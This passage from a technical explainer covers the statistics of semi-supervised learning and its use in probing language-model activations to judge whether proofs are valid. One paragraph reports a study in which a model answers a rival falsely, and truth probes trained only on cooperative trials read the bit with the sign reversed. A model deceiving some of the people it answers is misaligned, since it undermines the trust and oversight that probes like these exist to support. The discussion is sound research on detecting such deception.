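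Their method reveals them by checking which inputs are connected. Two inputs count as connected if a chain of unlabeled inputs joins them, with short steps and similar density throughout. This works if the margin is wide compared with the distance between neighboring unlabeled inputs. In a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, $m$ evenly spread unlabeled inputs are about $m^{-1/d}$ apart, and $n$ labeled ones are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart. These two distances separate the cases in the table, which shows how fast squared error falls when the target is a number, such as a referee's score. In the exponent, α measures how smooth the target and the density are.

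| Margin | Labels alone | Labels and unlabeled data | Does unlabeled data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap wider than $n^{-1/d}$ | $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$ | $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$ | No |
| Gap between $m^{-1/d}$ and $n^{-1/d}$ | $n^{-1/d}$ | $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$ | Yes |
| Gap or overlap narrower than $m^{-1/d}$ | $n^{-1/d}$ | $n^{-1/d}$ | No |
| Overlap wider than $m^{-1/d}$ | $n^{-1/d}$ | $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$ | Yes |

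Unlabeled data helps when the gap between clusters is too narrow to locate the clusters from the labeled inputs but wide enough to locate them from the unlabeled ones. In that range, a supervised learner blurs its predictions across the boundary, while a semi-supervised learner does as well as the informed one. For separate clusters with a fixed gap, this advantage disappears as $n$ grows, because $n^{-1/d}$ eventually shrinks below the gap. But when components overlap, only a change in density marks the edge of the overlap, and by these rates a supervised learner never catches up.

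In two dimensions, 100 labeled proofs are about 0.1 apart and 10,000 unlabeled ones about 0.01 apart, so unlabeled data could help with gaps between 0.01 and 0.1 wide. But the guarantee behind the table requires far more unlabeled data. The full analysis, in Singh, Nowak and Zhu's *Finite sample analysis of semi-supervised learning*, adds an error of order $n\,m^{-1/d}$, because any of the labeled inputs may fall in the blurry strip along a boundary. Here that term is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The rates in the table require $m$ to be much larger than $n^{2d}$, which is 100 million here.

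For valid-or-flawed labels, the possible gain is larger. If each of two separate clusters has its own most likely label, the informed learner's excess risk falls exponentially in $n$. If the gap between the clusters is too narrow for a supervised learner to detect, its excess risk falls no faster than $n^{-1/d}$, because it can locate the boundary only to within the spacing of its labeled inputs. In that case, a semi-supervised learner needs only about $\log n$ labels, up to a constant, to match a supervised learner with $n$.

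For numerical targets, Singh and colleagues' estimator also does no worse than the supervised limit when it cannot find the decision sets. They note that this protection against harm can fail if the number of decision sets grows with the amount of data, since the method would then split the problem into too many small pieces.

### Activations with thousands of dimensions

The distance between neighboring inputs depends heavily on the dimension. The table below shows this distance for 100 labeled and 10,000 unlabeled inputs, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

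| Dimension | Labeled spacing | Unlabeled spacing | Extra inputs needed to halve a spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 4 times as many |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1,024 times as many |
| 4,096 | 0.9989 | 0.9978 | about $10^{1233}$ times as many |

At 4,096 dimensions, as in the Llama example, there is almost no window where unlabeled proofs help. A hundred times as much data leaves the spacing almost unchanged. Rigollet's procedure has the same problem. With a standard density estimate and a moderately smooth density, halving the error from misplaced clusters takes 128 times as many inputs in 10 dimensions and $2^{2050}$ times as many in 4,096.

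Knowing the clusters may also help more in high dimensions. Ben-David and colleagues estimate that under a cluster assumption like Rigollet's, a supervised learner in $d$ dimensions needs at most about $d$ times as many labels as one that knows P(X). Their supervised learner assigns each input to the nearest of several centers, so the estimate applies to clusters that can be separated this way. The estimate is only an upper limit, but at 4,096 dimensions it allows for a very large advantage from knowing P(X), though clusters are also hardest to find in such high dimensions.

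The discussion so far assumes that the activations spread out in every direction. They might instead lie close to a curved surface of much lower dimension, as a crumpled sheet of paper is still two-dimensional. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, call this the manifold assumption and explain that a learner can then work in the lower dimension. Singh and colleagues conjecture that their analysis would carry over, with the margin replaced by the surface's curvature and how close separate parts of it come to each other.

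The group can estimate this lower dimension without labels, because it is a property of P(X). But it would have to be very low to help, since even at 20 dimensions, halving the spacing between inputs takes about a million times as many inputs. A low dimension would also only make clusters easier to find, whatever they represented.

*High-dimensional Semi-supervised Classification via the Fermat Distance* (Tan and Zang, 2026) exploits such a surface by measuring the distance between two inputs along chains of other inputs. Each step adds its length raised to a power α greater than 1, and the distance is the smallest total over all chains. (This α is unrelated to the smoothness in the rates above.) With α = 2, one step of length 10 adds 100, while ten steps of length 1 add only 10 in total. Paths through crowded regions are therefore shorter than paths across sparse gaps. A new proof gets its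 label from its nearest labeled neighbors under this distance, so the method never has to identify the clusters explicitly.

Under a slightly stronger cluster assumption, Tan and Zang bound the excess risk inside the clusters by

$$e^{-C n/\log n}+e^{-\theta N^{(1-\lambda)/(d+2\alpha)}},$$

where $N$ is the total number of inputs, $d$ is the dimension of the surface and λ is now a constant between $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$ and 1. The second term is the cost of estimating the distance from data. It eventually falls faster than Rigollet's polynomial term, but "eventually" can be a long way off. With α = 2 and $d$ = 10, the power of $N$ is below 1/28, so going from 10,000 proofs to a million multiplies the exponent by less than 1.18.

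Tan and Zang do not show that unlabeled data improves on the best supervised rate either. Their lower bound for methods that use only labeled data also falls exponentially in $n$, and they say proving a faster rate would require a very delicate choice of distributions.

Their simulations are more encouraging. They placed two interlocking crescents of points on two-dimensional surfaces, two of which sat in 500-dimensional spaces, and gave each method 300 unlabeled points and between 10 and 50 labels. The new classifiers were roughly 3 to 12 percentage points more accurate than ordinary nearest-neighbor classification on the labels alone. They did worst with α = 1, which ignores density. The large number of coordinates reduced accuracy only slightly, but the crescents were built so that the label followed the shape.

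### Looking for a sparse boundary

The low-density assumption is that the boundary between labels runs through regions with few inputs. Chapelle and colleagues treat it as equivalent to the cluster assumption, since a boundary through a crowded region would cut a cluster in two. In their example of handwritten digits, a shape halfway between a 0 and a 1 would be a very elongated zero, which people seldom write. The assumption is less plausible for proofs, because people and models often write proofs that are correct except for one small gap.

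The practical attraction is that a method can look for a sparse boundary without first estimating the density or finding the clusters. Entropy minimization, which Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio describe in a chapter of the same book, does this by rewarding confidence. It chooses the classifier that maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(y_i\mid x_i)-c\sum_{j=1}^{m}H(x_j),$$

where

$$H(x)=-\sum_{y}P(y\mid x)\log P(y\mid x).$$

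The left-hand sum measures the fit to the labeled proofs. The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the classifier is about an unlabeled proof, and is 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 0.06 at 99%. A classifier whose probabilities change gradually is uncertain near its boundary, so if the boundary runs through a dense region, many unlabeled proofs have high entropy. Moving the boundary to a sparser region lowers the total entropy. The weight $c$ sets how much the unlabeled proofs count.

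There are two ways around this pressure. A classifier whose probabilities jump abruptly can be confident on both sides of any boundary, so Grandvalet and Bengio add a penalty that keeps it smooth. And if there are no labels, a classifier can reach zero entropy by calling every proof valid. (The label-free probe of Burns and colleagues also has a term that rewards confidence.)

A transductive support vector machine pursues the same goal with a margin, which here means the distance between the boundary and the nearest inputs. An ordinary support vector machine separates the labeled proofs with the widest margin it can. The transductive version also picks labels for the unlabeled proofs, so that one boundary separates everything with a wide margin. Thorsten Joachims, in another chapter of the book, allows some inputs to violate the margin at a cost. If $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$ is the classifier's score,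 the method minimizes

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\,1-y_i s(x_i))+C^{*}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max(0,\,1-|s(x_j)|).$$

The absolute value appears because the label that gives an unlabeled proof the lowest loss always matches the sign of its score. A proof with a score of 0.2 has a loss of 0.8, and one with a score of −1.5 has a loss of zero, so minimizing the loss tends to move the boundary away from unlabeled proofs on either side.

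Finding the best solution is hard because there are so many possible labelings. One common procedure is to train a classifier on the labeled proofs, use it to assign pseudolabels to the rest, and retrain repeatedly while slowly raising the weight of the unlabeled proofs. If the starting classifier is poor, its mistakes can become part of the training data.

### When the sparsest boundary is wrong

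Ben-David and colleagues tested the low-density assumption on mixtures where the right answer is easy to calculate. Each mixture has two equally common labels, and the inputs for each label lie on a line, in a distribution with a single peak.

In the simplest mixture, flawed proofs have scores from a Gaussian centered at 0 and valid ones from a Gaussian centered at 2, both with standard deviation 1. The best threshold is 1, which misclassifies 15.9% of the proofs. The combined density has a single peak, also at 1, so the best boundary runs through the densest point. A method that searched for the sparsest region would push the threshold into one of the tails, where nearly every proof gets the same label and the error approaches 50%. If the centers were 4 apart, as in the earlier example of two clouds, the density would dip at the midpoint and the same method would succeed.

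A boundary placed in a visible valley can also be wrong. In another mixture, the valid proofs are centered at 4 with a standard deviation of 2, while the flawed ones are still centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is 1.66, but the density is lowest at 2.36, because the wider distribution extends further toward the narrow one.

| Threshold | Flawed proofs misclassified | Valid proofs misclassified | Overall error |
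|---|---|---|---|
| 1.66 (best) | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| 2.36 (sparsest) | 0.9% | 20.6% | 10.7% |

Ben-David and colleagues report errors of 0.17 for the best threshold and 0.21 for the threshold at the sparsest point. These appear to be the sums of the error rates for the two labels. If the labels are equally common, the overall errors are half as large, but the error at the sparsest point is still about a quarter higher than the best. They also construct densities with straight sides for which it is twice the best.

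They present these as cases where the cluster assumption holds in its loose, verbal form, since each label has its own hump, but Rigollet's definition rules them out. In the mixture with unequal widths, the density at the best threshold is 0.1006, slightly above the 0.0998 at the peak of the right-hand hump. Any density cutoff low enough to include part of the right-hand hump therefore leaves the left-hand cluster extending past 1.66, where the most likely label changes. A histogram of unlabeled scores would show two humps with a valley between them, so the group would need some labels from near the valley to discover this.

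### Unlabeled data and wrong models

Another way to use unlabeled data is to model how inputs and labels arise together, for example with one Gaussian distribution per label, and fit the model to the labeled and unlabeled data together. Fabio Cozman and Ira Cohen showed in the same book that unlabeled data can make such a classifier less accurate if the model is wrong, even with unlimited data and perfect fitting.

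In their fictitious example, the task is to predict a baby's sex from whether the mother craved chocolate and whether she gained little weight. Half the babies are boys. The mothers of 90% of the boys and 20% of the girls had the craving. Low weight gain depends only on the craving, and occurs in 20% of mothers who had it and 70% of those who didn't. The best rule is to predict a boy if the mother craved chocolate and a girl otherwise, which is wrong 15% of the time.

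The classifier, however, wrongly assumes that craving and weight gain are unrelated among mothers of babies of the same sex. It still learns the best rule from labeled cases, but when it is trained almost entirely on unlabeled cases, it predicts a girl when a mother had the craving but gained little weight, and its error rises to 22%.

The cause is a change in what the classifier is trying to fit. If a share $r$ of the data has labels, then with enough data the fitted parameters θ maximize

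$$r\,E[\log p(X,Y\mid\theta)]+(1-r)\,E[\log p(X\mid\theta)].$$

If the model is right, the same θ maximizes both terms, and unlabeled data only makes the estimate more precise. If the model is wrong, the two terms can be maximized by different parameters, and the right-hand term is larger for parameters that describe the inputs well, whether or not they predict the labels. In the example, craving and weight gain are correlated within each sex. The model can't represent that correlation, so it compensates by exaggerating the differences between the sexes. It estimates that 78% of mothers of girls and 7% of mothers of boys have low weight gain, when the true figures are 60% and 25%. With 100 labeled proofs and 10,000 unlabeled ones, the right-hand term would carry 99% of the weight.

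Whether unlabeled data does this damage depends on how the model is wrong and how many labels are available. In a Gaussian example where the model ignores a correlation within one class, unlabeled data raises the error from 7.4% to 8.1%, but it improves the classifier if the correlation has the opposite sign. In *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks*, Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo found that on the Adult census dataset, unlabeled cases helped a simple classifier with 30 labels but hurt it when more labels were available. With very few labels, the estimates vary so much that stabilizing them can be worth some bias. Cozman and colleagues suggest treating a rise in error as a sign that the model is wrong, but detecting the rise requires correct labels.

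### What the clusters follow

Before using any of these methods, the group has to ask whether its clusters follow validity or some other property, such as topic, format or sentiment.

Chapelle and colleagues argue that the existence of classes makes the cluster assumption reasonable, because people would be unlikely to divide a continuum of objects into separate classes. This makes sense for categories that people form by noticing similarities, such as digits or animals. Validity is a different sort of category, because changing one sign can make a valid proof flawed while leaving nearly every word the same. The model's activations may therefore barely change unless it has detected the error.

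Joachims's argument for wide margins in text relies on shared vocabulary. Documents containing "nuclear," "physics" and "atom" tend to overlap, as do documents containing "parsley," "basil" and "salt." A boundary between the two groups works very well when the label is the topic. In a collection of proofs, shared vocabulary could separate number theory from topology, and differences in format or in how confident the tone is could also split the proofs. In the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the most prominent split followed the opinions of a fictional character.

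If the clusters follow topic rather than validity, voting won't reveal the problem. Suppose 60% of the proofs in each of two clusters, number theory and topology, are valid. With about 65 labels from each, both votes will probably come out "valid," and 40% of the proofs will have the wrong label. More unlabeled proofs would only locate the boundary between the two subjects more precisely.

The group can check for this with little effort. It can label the topic and format of every proof itself and see whether either one matches the clusters. It can also look at the most typical words in each cluster. In another chapter of the book, Kamal Nigam, Andrew McCallum and Tom Mitchell sorted messages from computer newsgroups into clusters, and the top ten words were enough to identify each one. The words for the graphics cluster included "jpeg," "image" and "gif." If ten words describe a cluster of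 proofs that well, the cluster probably follows subject matter.

Testing whether the clusters match validity requires some correct labels. If experts check 20 proofs from each of two clusters and find 19 valid in one and 2 in the other, the clusters line up with validity, at least for proofs that experts can check. If they find 12 valid in each, the activations may contain no usable information about validity, or they may contain it along a different direction from the one that separates the clusters. To tell which, the group can train a probe on labeled proofs from one cluster and see whether it is more accurate on new proofs from that cluster than always guessing the majority label. If it is, the activations contain information about validity, but the clusters divide the proofs by something else.

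## How many labels an unlabeled set can replace

If the clusters line up with validity, the group needs labels only to find out which cluster is which. Castelli and Cover (1995) worked out how quickly labels settle this. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018) lists their assumptions. Each of the two classes corresponds to exactly one component of a mixture. The learner knows the shape and share of both components, but not which class each represents.

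Unlimited unlabeled proofs would give the group this knowledge if the mixture is identifiable, which Mey and Loog explain as being able to infer it uniquely from unlabeled data alone. A mixture of two Gaussians is identifiable. If the components could have any shape, the mixture would not be identifiable, because the group could split the same P(X) in infinitely many ways.

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the densities of the two components and η the share of the first. The learner has to choose between two hypotheses about the names, and after $n$ labels its excess risk is at most roughly

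$$\Big(2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\int\sqrt{f_1(x)f_2(x)}\,dx\Big)^{n}.$$

The integral measures how much the components overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical components. For two equal Gaussian clouds centered at +2 and −2 it is $e^{-2}$, so each additional label shrinks the bound by a factor of 7.4. With centers at +0.5 and −0.5, each label shrinks it by only 12%. Naming the clouds takes fewer labels when their shares are unequal, because the frequency of each label also helps identify which cloud is which. If one cloud were nine times the size of the other, the factor in front of the integral would fall from 1 to 0.6. If nearly every expert report comes back "flawed," the large cloud is probably the flawed one.

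Castelli and Cover (1996), in *The relative value of labeled and unlabeled samples in pattern recognition*, let the shares be unknown too, so the learner must estimate them from $m$ unlabeled cases. The excess risk is then of order $1/m$ plus the naming term above, provided $m$ is much larger than $n^3$. With 10,000 unlabeled proofs and centers at ±2, the naming term drops below $1/m$ after five labels. Until then, each additional label shrinks the naming term by a factor of 7.4, while shrinking the $1/m$ term by the same factor would take 7.4 times as many unlabeled proofs. In this sense, Castelli and Cover call labels "exponentially more valuable" than unlabeled cases. The description applies to the few labels used for naming, without which the group has no classifier.

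The same paper compares the value of labeled and unlabeled data in a simpler problem, where the learner knows which component is which and needs to estimate only their shares. Their relative value is the ratio of their Fisher information, which measures how precisely each case determines the unknown share. For equal clouds centered at ±2, a proof's position nearly determines its label, so an unlabeled proof carries about 93% as much information as a labeled one. For clouds centered at ±0.5, it carries about 20% as much.

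The number of labels needed grows with the number of classes. Suppose the group wants to sort flawed proofs by type of error, and the activations form 20 equally common clusters, one for each type. Even if the clusters don't overlap, the group would have to label about 72 randomly chosen proofs on average to get at least one from every cluster. Dan and colleagues show that $K$ classes require on the order of $K\log K$ labels, under conditions that also allow clusters to overlap.

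### When the mixture model is slightly wrong

Real activations won't form exact Gaussians. *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect* (Sinha and Belkin, 2007) analyzes how much of the exponential gain remains when the true density of each class differs from its best-fitting component by at most ε, under a measure that also requires the difference to be smooth. The excess risk still falls exponentially with the number of labels, but only until it is of order ε. After that it falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, because each component already has the right label and the remaining errors come from a slightly misplaced boundary. To move the boundary, the learner has to drop the model and fit the labels directly.

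Unlabeled data stops being useful at about the same point. Once the group has estimated the best-fitting components to within ε, estimating a wrong model more precisely doesn't help. Sinha and Belkin put this point at about $d^3/\varepsilon^3$ unlabeled cases in $d$ dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.05, that is 8,000 cases in one dimension and 8 million in ten. The limit may come sooner, because later work has proved faster rates for estimating the components than the one used here.

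Cozman and Cohen's example showed that a wrong model can make unlabeled data harmful. Sinha and Belkin's theorem limits this harm, but only when each component closely matches one class. If the clusters follow topic instead of class, ε is large and the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

Some real datasets fit the model poorly. Țifrea and colleagues fitted one round Gaussian to each class on ten datasets, using all the labels. For handwritten 0s and 1s, the resulting boundary misclassified 0.9% of the images, compared with 0.1% for an ordinary linear classifier. On the musk dataset, the figures were 27.0% and 3.7%. A group with data like musk could fit the model perfectly and name both clusters correctly, but its error rate would still be about 23 percentage points higher than the linear classifier's.

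Dan and colleagues separate naming each region from finding the boundaries between regions. Even when the learned mixture is wrong, a majority vote can assign the right names as long as each region contains more of its own class than of any other. The classifier's accuracy then depends on how far the learned mixture is from the true one.

### What one unlabeled case is worth

Castelli and Cover assumed that the learner knows the shape of each component. Țifrea and colleagues study a learner that must also find the boundary, and compare how much labeled and unlabeled cases help it do so.

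They use the two equal, round clouds from before, centered at β and −β in $d$ dimensions. Each cloud has a spread of 1 in every direction, so the distance $s$ from the origin to each center measures signal relative to noise. The lowest possible error rate is Φ(−s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

With labels, the learner can multiply each input by its label, +1 or −1, which flips the flawed proofs onto the valid ones. The average of these products estimates β, a signal of length $s$. Without labels, the plain average is near zero, but the learner can use the variance, which is $1+s^2$ along the line through the two centers and 1 in every other direction. The direction of greatest variance, or first principal component, therefore points along β or −β. The signal is now the extra variance, $s^2$, instead of $s$.

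At $s$ = 0.5, the signal is therefore 0.5 with labels and 0.25 without. The number of cases needed to find a direction grows as the inverse square of the signal, so it takes about $1/s^2$ times as many unlabeled cases as labeled ones, which is four times as many here. The minimax rates reflect this, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The middle rate assumes that someone supplies the sign.

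| Data | Excess risk of the best method |
|---|---|
| $n$ labeled cases | $e^{-s^2/2}\,\dfrac{d}{s\,n}$ |
| $m$ unlabeled cases | $e^{-s^2/2}\,\dfrac{d}{s^3 m}$ |
| Both | $e^{-s^2/2}\,\dfrac{d}{s\,n+s^3 m}$ |

Earlier papers had established the rates for labeled data alone and unlabeled data alone, and Țifrea and colleagues proved the rate for the two combined. The denominator of the combined rate equals $s\,(n+s^2m)$, so $m$ unlabeled cases count as about $s^2m$ labeled ones.

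| Distance $s$ | Lowest possible error | Value of one unlabeled case, in labels | Labels matched by 7,000 unlabeled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46.0% | 0.01 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 40.1% | 0.06 | 440 |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 0.25 | 1,750 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 1 | 7,000 |

The rate of $s^2$ can't continue beyond $s$ = 1, because a learner can always discard a label, so an unlabeled case is never worth more than a labeled one. Țifrea and colleagues note that beyond this point a learner estimates the centers at the same rate from either kind of data. *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from an exact calculation in high dimensions. When the clusters are well separated, a learner without labels does about as well as one with both kinds of data.

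Among its conditions, the theorem requires the number of unlabeled cases to be at least of order $d\log(dm)/s^6$, which is severe when $s$ is small. In two dimensions with $s$ = 0.5, that is about 1,200 cases if we leave out the constant, so 7,000 may well be enough. At $s$ = 0.1 it is about 19 million, so the table's figure of 70 labels is only a ratio between the two rates.

The excess risk also has a ceiling, because random guessing has an excess of order $s$ when the clouds nearly coincide. The data improves on guessing only if $n+s^2m$ is larger than about $d/s^2$. At $s$ = 0.1 in two dimensions, this threshold is 200 labels, so 70 is too few.

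Activations have the same problem because they are also high-dimensional. With 4,096 dimensions and $s$ = 0.5, the threshold is about 16,000 labels, and the group's 10,000 unlabeled proofs count as only 2,500. The group would have to reduce the number of dimensions first, as Țifrea and colleagues did by keeping 20 principal components of their digit images. That step can discard the information about validity if validity accounts for little of the variance.

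### Why combining the two adds so little

Țifrea and colleagues prove that, for these clouds, a method that uses both labeled and unlabeled data can't learn at a faster rate than the best method limited to one of them. The effective number of labels is $n+s^2m$, which is at most twice the larger of its two terms. A learner that uses only the more informative dataset is therefore always within a constant factor of the combined rate.

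Their comparison of rates makes the same point. Leaving out constants, adding unlabeled data multiplies the excess risk of the best supervised method by

$$\frac{n}{n+s^2m},$$

and using the labels to help place the boundary multiplies the excess risk of the best unsupervised method by

$$\frac{s^2m}{n+s^2m}.$$

These fractions add up to 1, so they cannot both shrink toward zero however the two datasets grow.

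The lower bound holds for every possible method because it is based on how much evidence the data provide. The proof takes a large set of candidate centers that are hard to tell apart and measures how much each case helps to distinguish them. An unlabeled case contributes about $s^2$ times as much as a labeled one, and the contributions add. A method can therefore reach the optimal rate by switching between two strategies. If $s$ is below about $\sqrt{n/m}$, it uses only the labeled cases. Otherwise, it finds the boundary from the unlabeled cases and uses the labels only to determine the sign. If $s$ is too small for either dataset to be useful, it guesses. This procedure requires knowing $s$.

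Minimax rates hide constant factors, and Țifrea and colleagues went on to show that these can matter. They averaged the supervised and unsupervised estimates of β with a weight between them. If the two estimates have squared errors $a$ and $b$, are independent, and at least one is right on average, the best weight gives a squared error of

$$\frac{ab}{a+b}.$$

Combining two estimates with errors of 4 each halves the error to 2. Combining estimates with errors of 1 and 9 gives an error of 0.9, hardly better than the good estimate alone.

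In two-dimensional simulations with 20 labels and 2,000 unlabeled points, the weighted method had a lower error than either of its ingredients at every separation tested. Its advantage over the switching method was largest at moderate separations. It also improved on both ingredients on real data, a mix of tabular datasets and pairs of handwritten digits. The comparison favored the switching method, whose ingredient was chosen using the test set, while the weighted method's weight was chosen using only unlabeled data. Self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own confident pseudolabels, sometimes did better than the weighted method.

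The group with the proofs probably can't get this gain. At $s$ = 0.5, its unlabeled set counts as 2,500 labels, so the weighted average would help most if the group also had about 2,500 expert reports. Using 20 reports to refine the boundary would improve it by less than 1%.

*Semi-Supervised Sparse Gaussian Classification* (Azar and Nadler, 2024) adds the assumptions that the two centers differ in only $k$ of the $p$ coordinates and that the learner must finish in a reasonable amount of computing time. A number of unlabeled cases proportional to $k$ contains enough information to find those coordinates, but under a widely used computational hardness conjecture, any fast algorithm needs a number proportional to $k^2$. Azar and Nadler's algorithm first uses the labels to screen out most of the coordinates, then looks for the direction of greatest variance among the rest. For some sample sizes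 it succeeds, while under the same conjecture every fast method that uses only the labeled data or only the unlabeled data fails.

Unlabeled data saves a moderate number of labels. Suppose 28 of 4,096 coordinates matter and $s$ = 0.5. If the limiting formulas apply at this size, finding those coordinates would take about 1,100 labeled cases without unlabeled data, and about 740 with a number of unlabeled cases proportional to $k^{1.5}$. Whether so few coordinates of a model's activations hold the information about validity would have to be tested separately.

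### Setting the sign of a probe

The switching method's procedure for large unlabeled sets, which Țifrea and colleagues call UL+, carries over almost directly to a probe trained without labels. The group would take these steps:

1. Write each proof as a contrast pair, once followed by "valid" and once by "flawed," and record the activations for both.
2. Subtract the average activation of each version, which removes the effect of the words themselves, and then take the difference within each pair.
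3. Find the first principal component of the differences.
4. Use a few expert reports to decide which end of that direction means "valid."

If truth shifts the activations by a constant amount, the differences for valid proofs center on β and those for flawed proofs on −β, as in the two-cloud model. The methods Canavan and colleagues test include a probe built this way from the first principal component and contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) explains that finding the direction takes no labels because swapping the two members of a pair multiplies their difference by −1, which leaves the direction of greatest spread unchanged. The paper calls its axis "label-free up to sign" and uses labeled training data to fit one bit, the axis's orientation.

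Averaging in the second step assumes that valid and flawed proofs are about equally common. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, but a collection of hard proofs might be 90% flawed. The average difference would then contain some of the truth signal, and subtracting it would move the centers from β and −β to 1.8β and −0.2β. With $s$ = 2, a threshold at zero would misclassify about 31% of the proofs, while always answering "flawed" would misclassify only 10%. The group would have to use its labels, or an estimate of the shares, both to set the sign and to move the threshold.

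How many reports does the sign take? Suppose the direction is exactly right and the two clouds are equal. Multiply each labeled proof's score along the direction by its label. The results follow a normal distribution with mean $s$ and standard deviation 1 if the direction has the right sign. Their average over $n$ proofs has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the group picks the wrong sign if this average comes out negative. The probability of that is

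$$\Phi(-s\sqrt{n}).$$

With $s$ = 0.5 and 20 reports, the probability of getting the sign wrong is 1.3%. Getting it below 1% takes 22 reports at $s$ = 0.5 but 542 at $s$ = 0.1. With $s$ = 2 and three reports, it is 0.03%, compared with 0.2% for a majority vote, which ignores how far each proof lies from the boundary.

At $s$ = 0.5, a wrong sign turns an accuracy of 69.1% into 30.9%. With 20 reports, the 1.3% chance of a wrong sign adds about half a percentage point to the expected error. By the formula above, a misplaced boundary adds about 0.1 points in two dimensions with 10,000 unlabeled proofs, so the sign is the larger problem. Doubling the reports to 40 cuts the expected error from a wrong sign to 0.03 points. To avoid a wrong sign, Țifrea and colleagues' theorem requires the number of labels to be at least of order $\log(m)/s^2$, which is about 37 here.

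The group needs more reports if the probe's direction is imperfect, because the cosine of the angle between that direction and the true one multiplies $s$ in the formula. With a cosine of 0.6, the group needs 2.8 times as many reports. If the direction is unrelated to validity, the cosine is zero and the choice of sign is no better than chance, however many reports the group has.

The group can't detect this from the shape of the clouds. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) analyzes the UL+ method as a way to estimate classifier accuracy. The method first estimates the separation between the two clouds of scores, then converts this into an accuracy. For clouds at ±2, the estimate would be 97.7%. But if the clouds separated polished proofs from rough ones, 97.7% would be the probe's accuracy at detecting polish.

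### Choosing the sign with unreliable labels

So far the reports have been correct. Suppose instead that hurried students mark the proofs, each mark is right 60% of the time, and the errors are independent. To isolate the effect of the errors, suppose also that the probe separates valid from flawed proofs perfectly, so the group needs the marks only to choose the probe's sign by majority vote. This vote is as likely to be right as one in a cluster where 60% of the proofs are valid. Hoeffding's inequality therefore guarantees 99% confidence with about 230 marks, and the exact calculation shows that about 130 are enough. Students could supply either number, but one expert report would have supplied the same single bit.

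Overlap between the clouds makes noisy marks much less useful. At $s$ = 0.5, reaching 99% confidence takes about 670 marks if we average the signed scores, but only 22 reports if the reports are correct.

The independence of the marks matters more here than their 60% accuracy. Suppose there is a 40% chance that all the students share a misconception that reverses their marks, and otherwise they make no mistakes. Each mark is still right with probability 60%, but the chance of getting the wrong sign is 40% whether there is one mark or 10,000, because the marks are either all right or all wrong.

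Systematic errors don't always have this effect. If students misjudge the same 40% of the proofs and are right about the rest, a random sample will still give the right sign for a perfect split, since most of its marks are correct. The vote gives the wrong sign if the misconception covers most of the proofs sampled. At 40% accuracy, about 130 marks give the wrong sign with 99% probability, and adding more marks raises that probability.

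Human misconceptions can do more harm when the activations contain a direction for what people believe as well as one for what is true. Suppose the group has found both directions, and students' marks match human belief every time and truth 60% of the time. The marks will favor the belief direction, and collecting more of them will only strengthen the preference. (A model trained on such marks can sometimes correct their errors, but that takes assumptions beyond the ones here.)

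Correct labels can't show which of two rules is right if they come only from cases where the rules agree. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a language model should report a secret bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the expected report are the same, so labels from those trials fit a rule that tracks either one. Jayabahu trained a probe on ally trials and tested it on rival trials, using a version of Gemma 2 that always answered the rival falsely. The probe was scored by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, for which guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.006, which means it separated the two values of the bit almost perfectly but with the sign reversed.

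Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, although they also had more training data. In a Llama model that followed the game from instructions, two probes were 100% accurate on ally trials, but one scored 0.080 on rival trials and the other 0.986. Only the ally trials were labeled, so accuracy on labeled data could not be used to choose between the two probes.

A few labels can resolve this if they include a proof on which truth and human belief differ. If the two agree on 90% of the group's proofs, each randomly chosen expert report has a 10% chance of covering one where they differ. Twenty reports include at least one such proof with probability 88%, and 44 do so with probability 99%. The experts must be right about those proofs, where other people tend to be wrong.

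## Agreement between independent views of the same case

The methods so far use one input per proof. If the group has two separate sources of information about each proof, it can also check whether they agree. Under strong assumptions, agreement can replace almost all of the labels. But when the sources share a mistake, the same calculations count that mistake as evidence of accuracy.

### Co-training

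Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, wanted to recognize the home pages of university courses. They had two kinds of evidence about each web page: the words on the page, and the words in links pointing to it from elsewhere. Each kind of evidence is a view, so the input has two parts, $X=(X_1,X_2)$. Their method, co-training, rests on two assumptions:

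- Each view is sufficient. Some classifier that uses only the page's words labels every page correctly, and so does some classifier that uses only the links.
- The views are independent given the label. Once we know that a page is a course home page, its text tells us nothing more about the links to it. (This would hold if the label caused both views and nothing else connected them.)

Sufficiency already makes unlabeled pages useful. Two pages with identical text must have the same label, and so must two pages with identical link words. If page A shares its text with page B, and B shares its link words with page C, a label for any one of them applies to all three.

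Independence adds much more. Suppose the group has two such views of each proof and half of the proofs are valid. It also has a weak predictor based on the first view, which passes 20% of the proofs. Of those, 60% are valid. This predictor is right only 54% of the time, but unlabeled proofs can turn it into an accurate classifier:

1. Run the predictor on every unlabeled proof. By Bayes' rule, it passes 24% of the valid proofs and 16% of the flawed ones.
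2. Use its verdicts as labels for the second view. These labels are wrong for 76% of the valid proofs and 16% of the flawed ones.
3. Because the views are independent given the label, these errors are unrelated to the second view. Valid proofs have a pass rate of 24% whatever their second view looks like, and flawed proofs have a pass rate of 16%.
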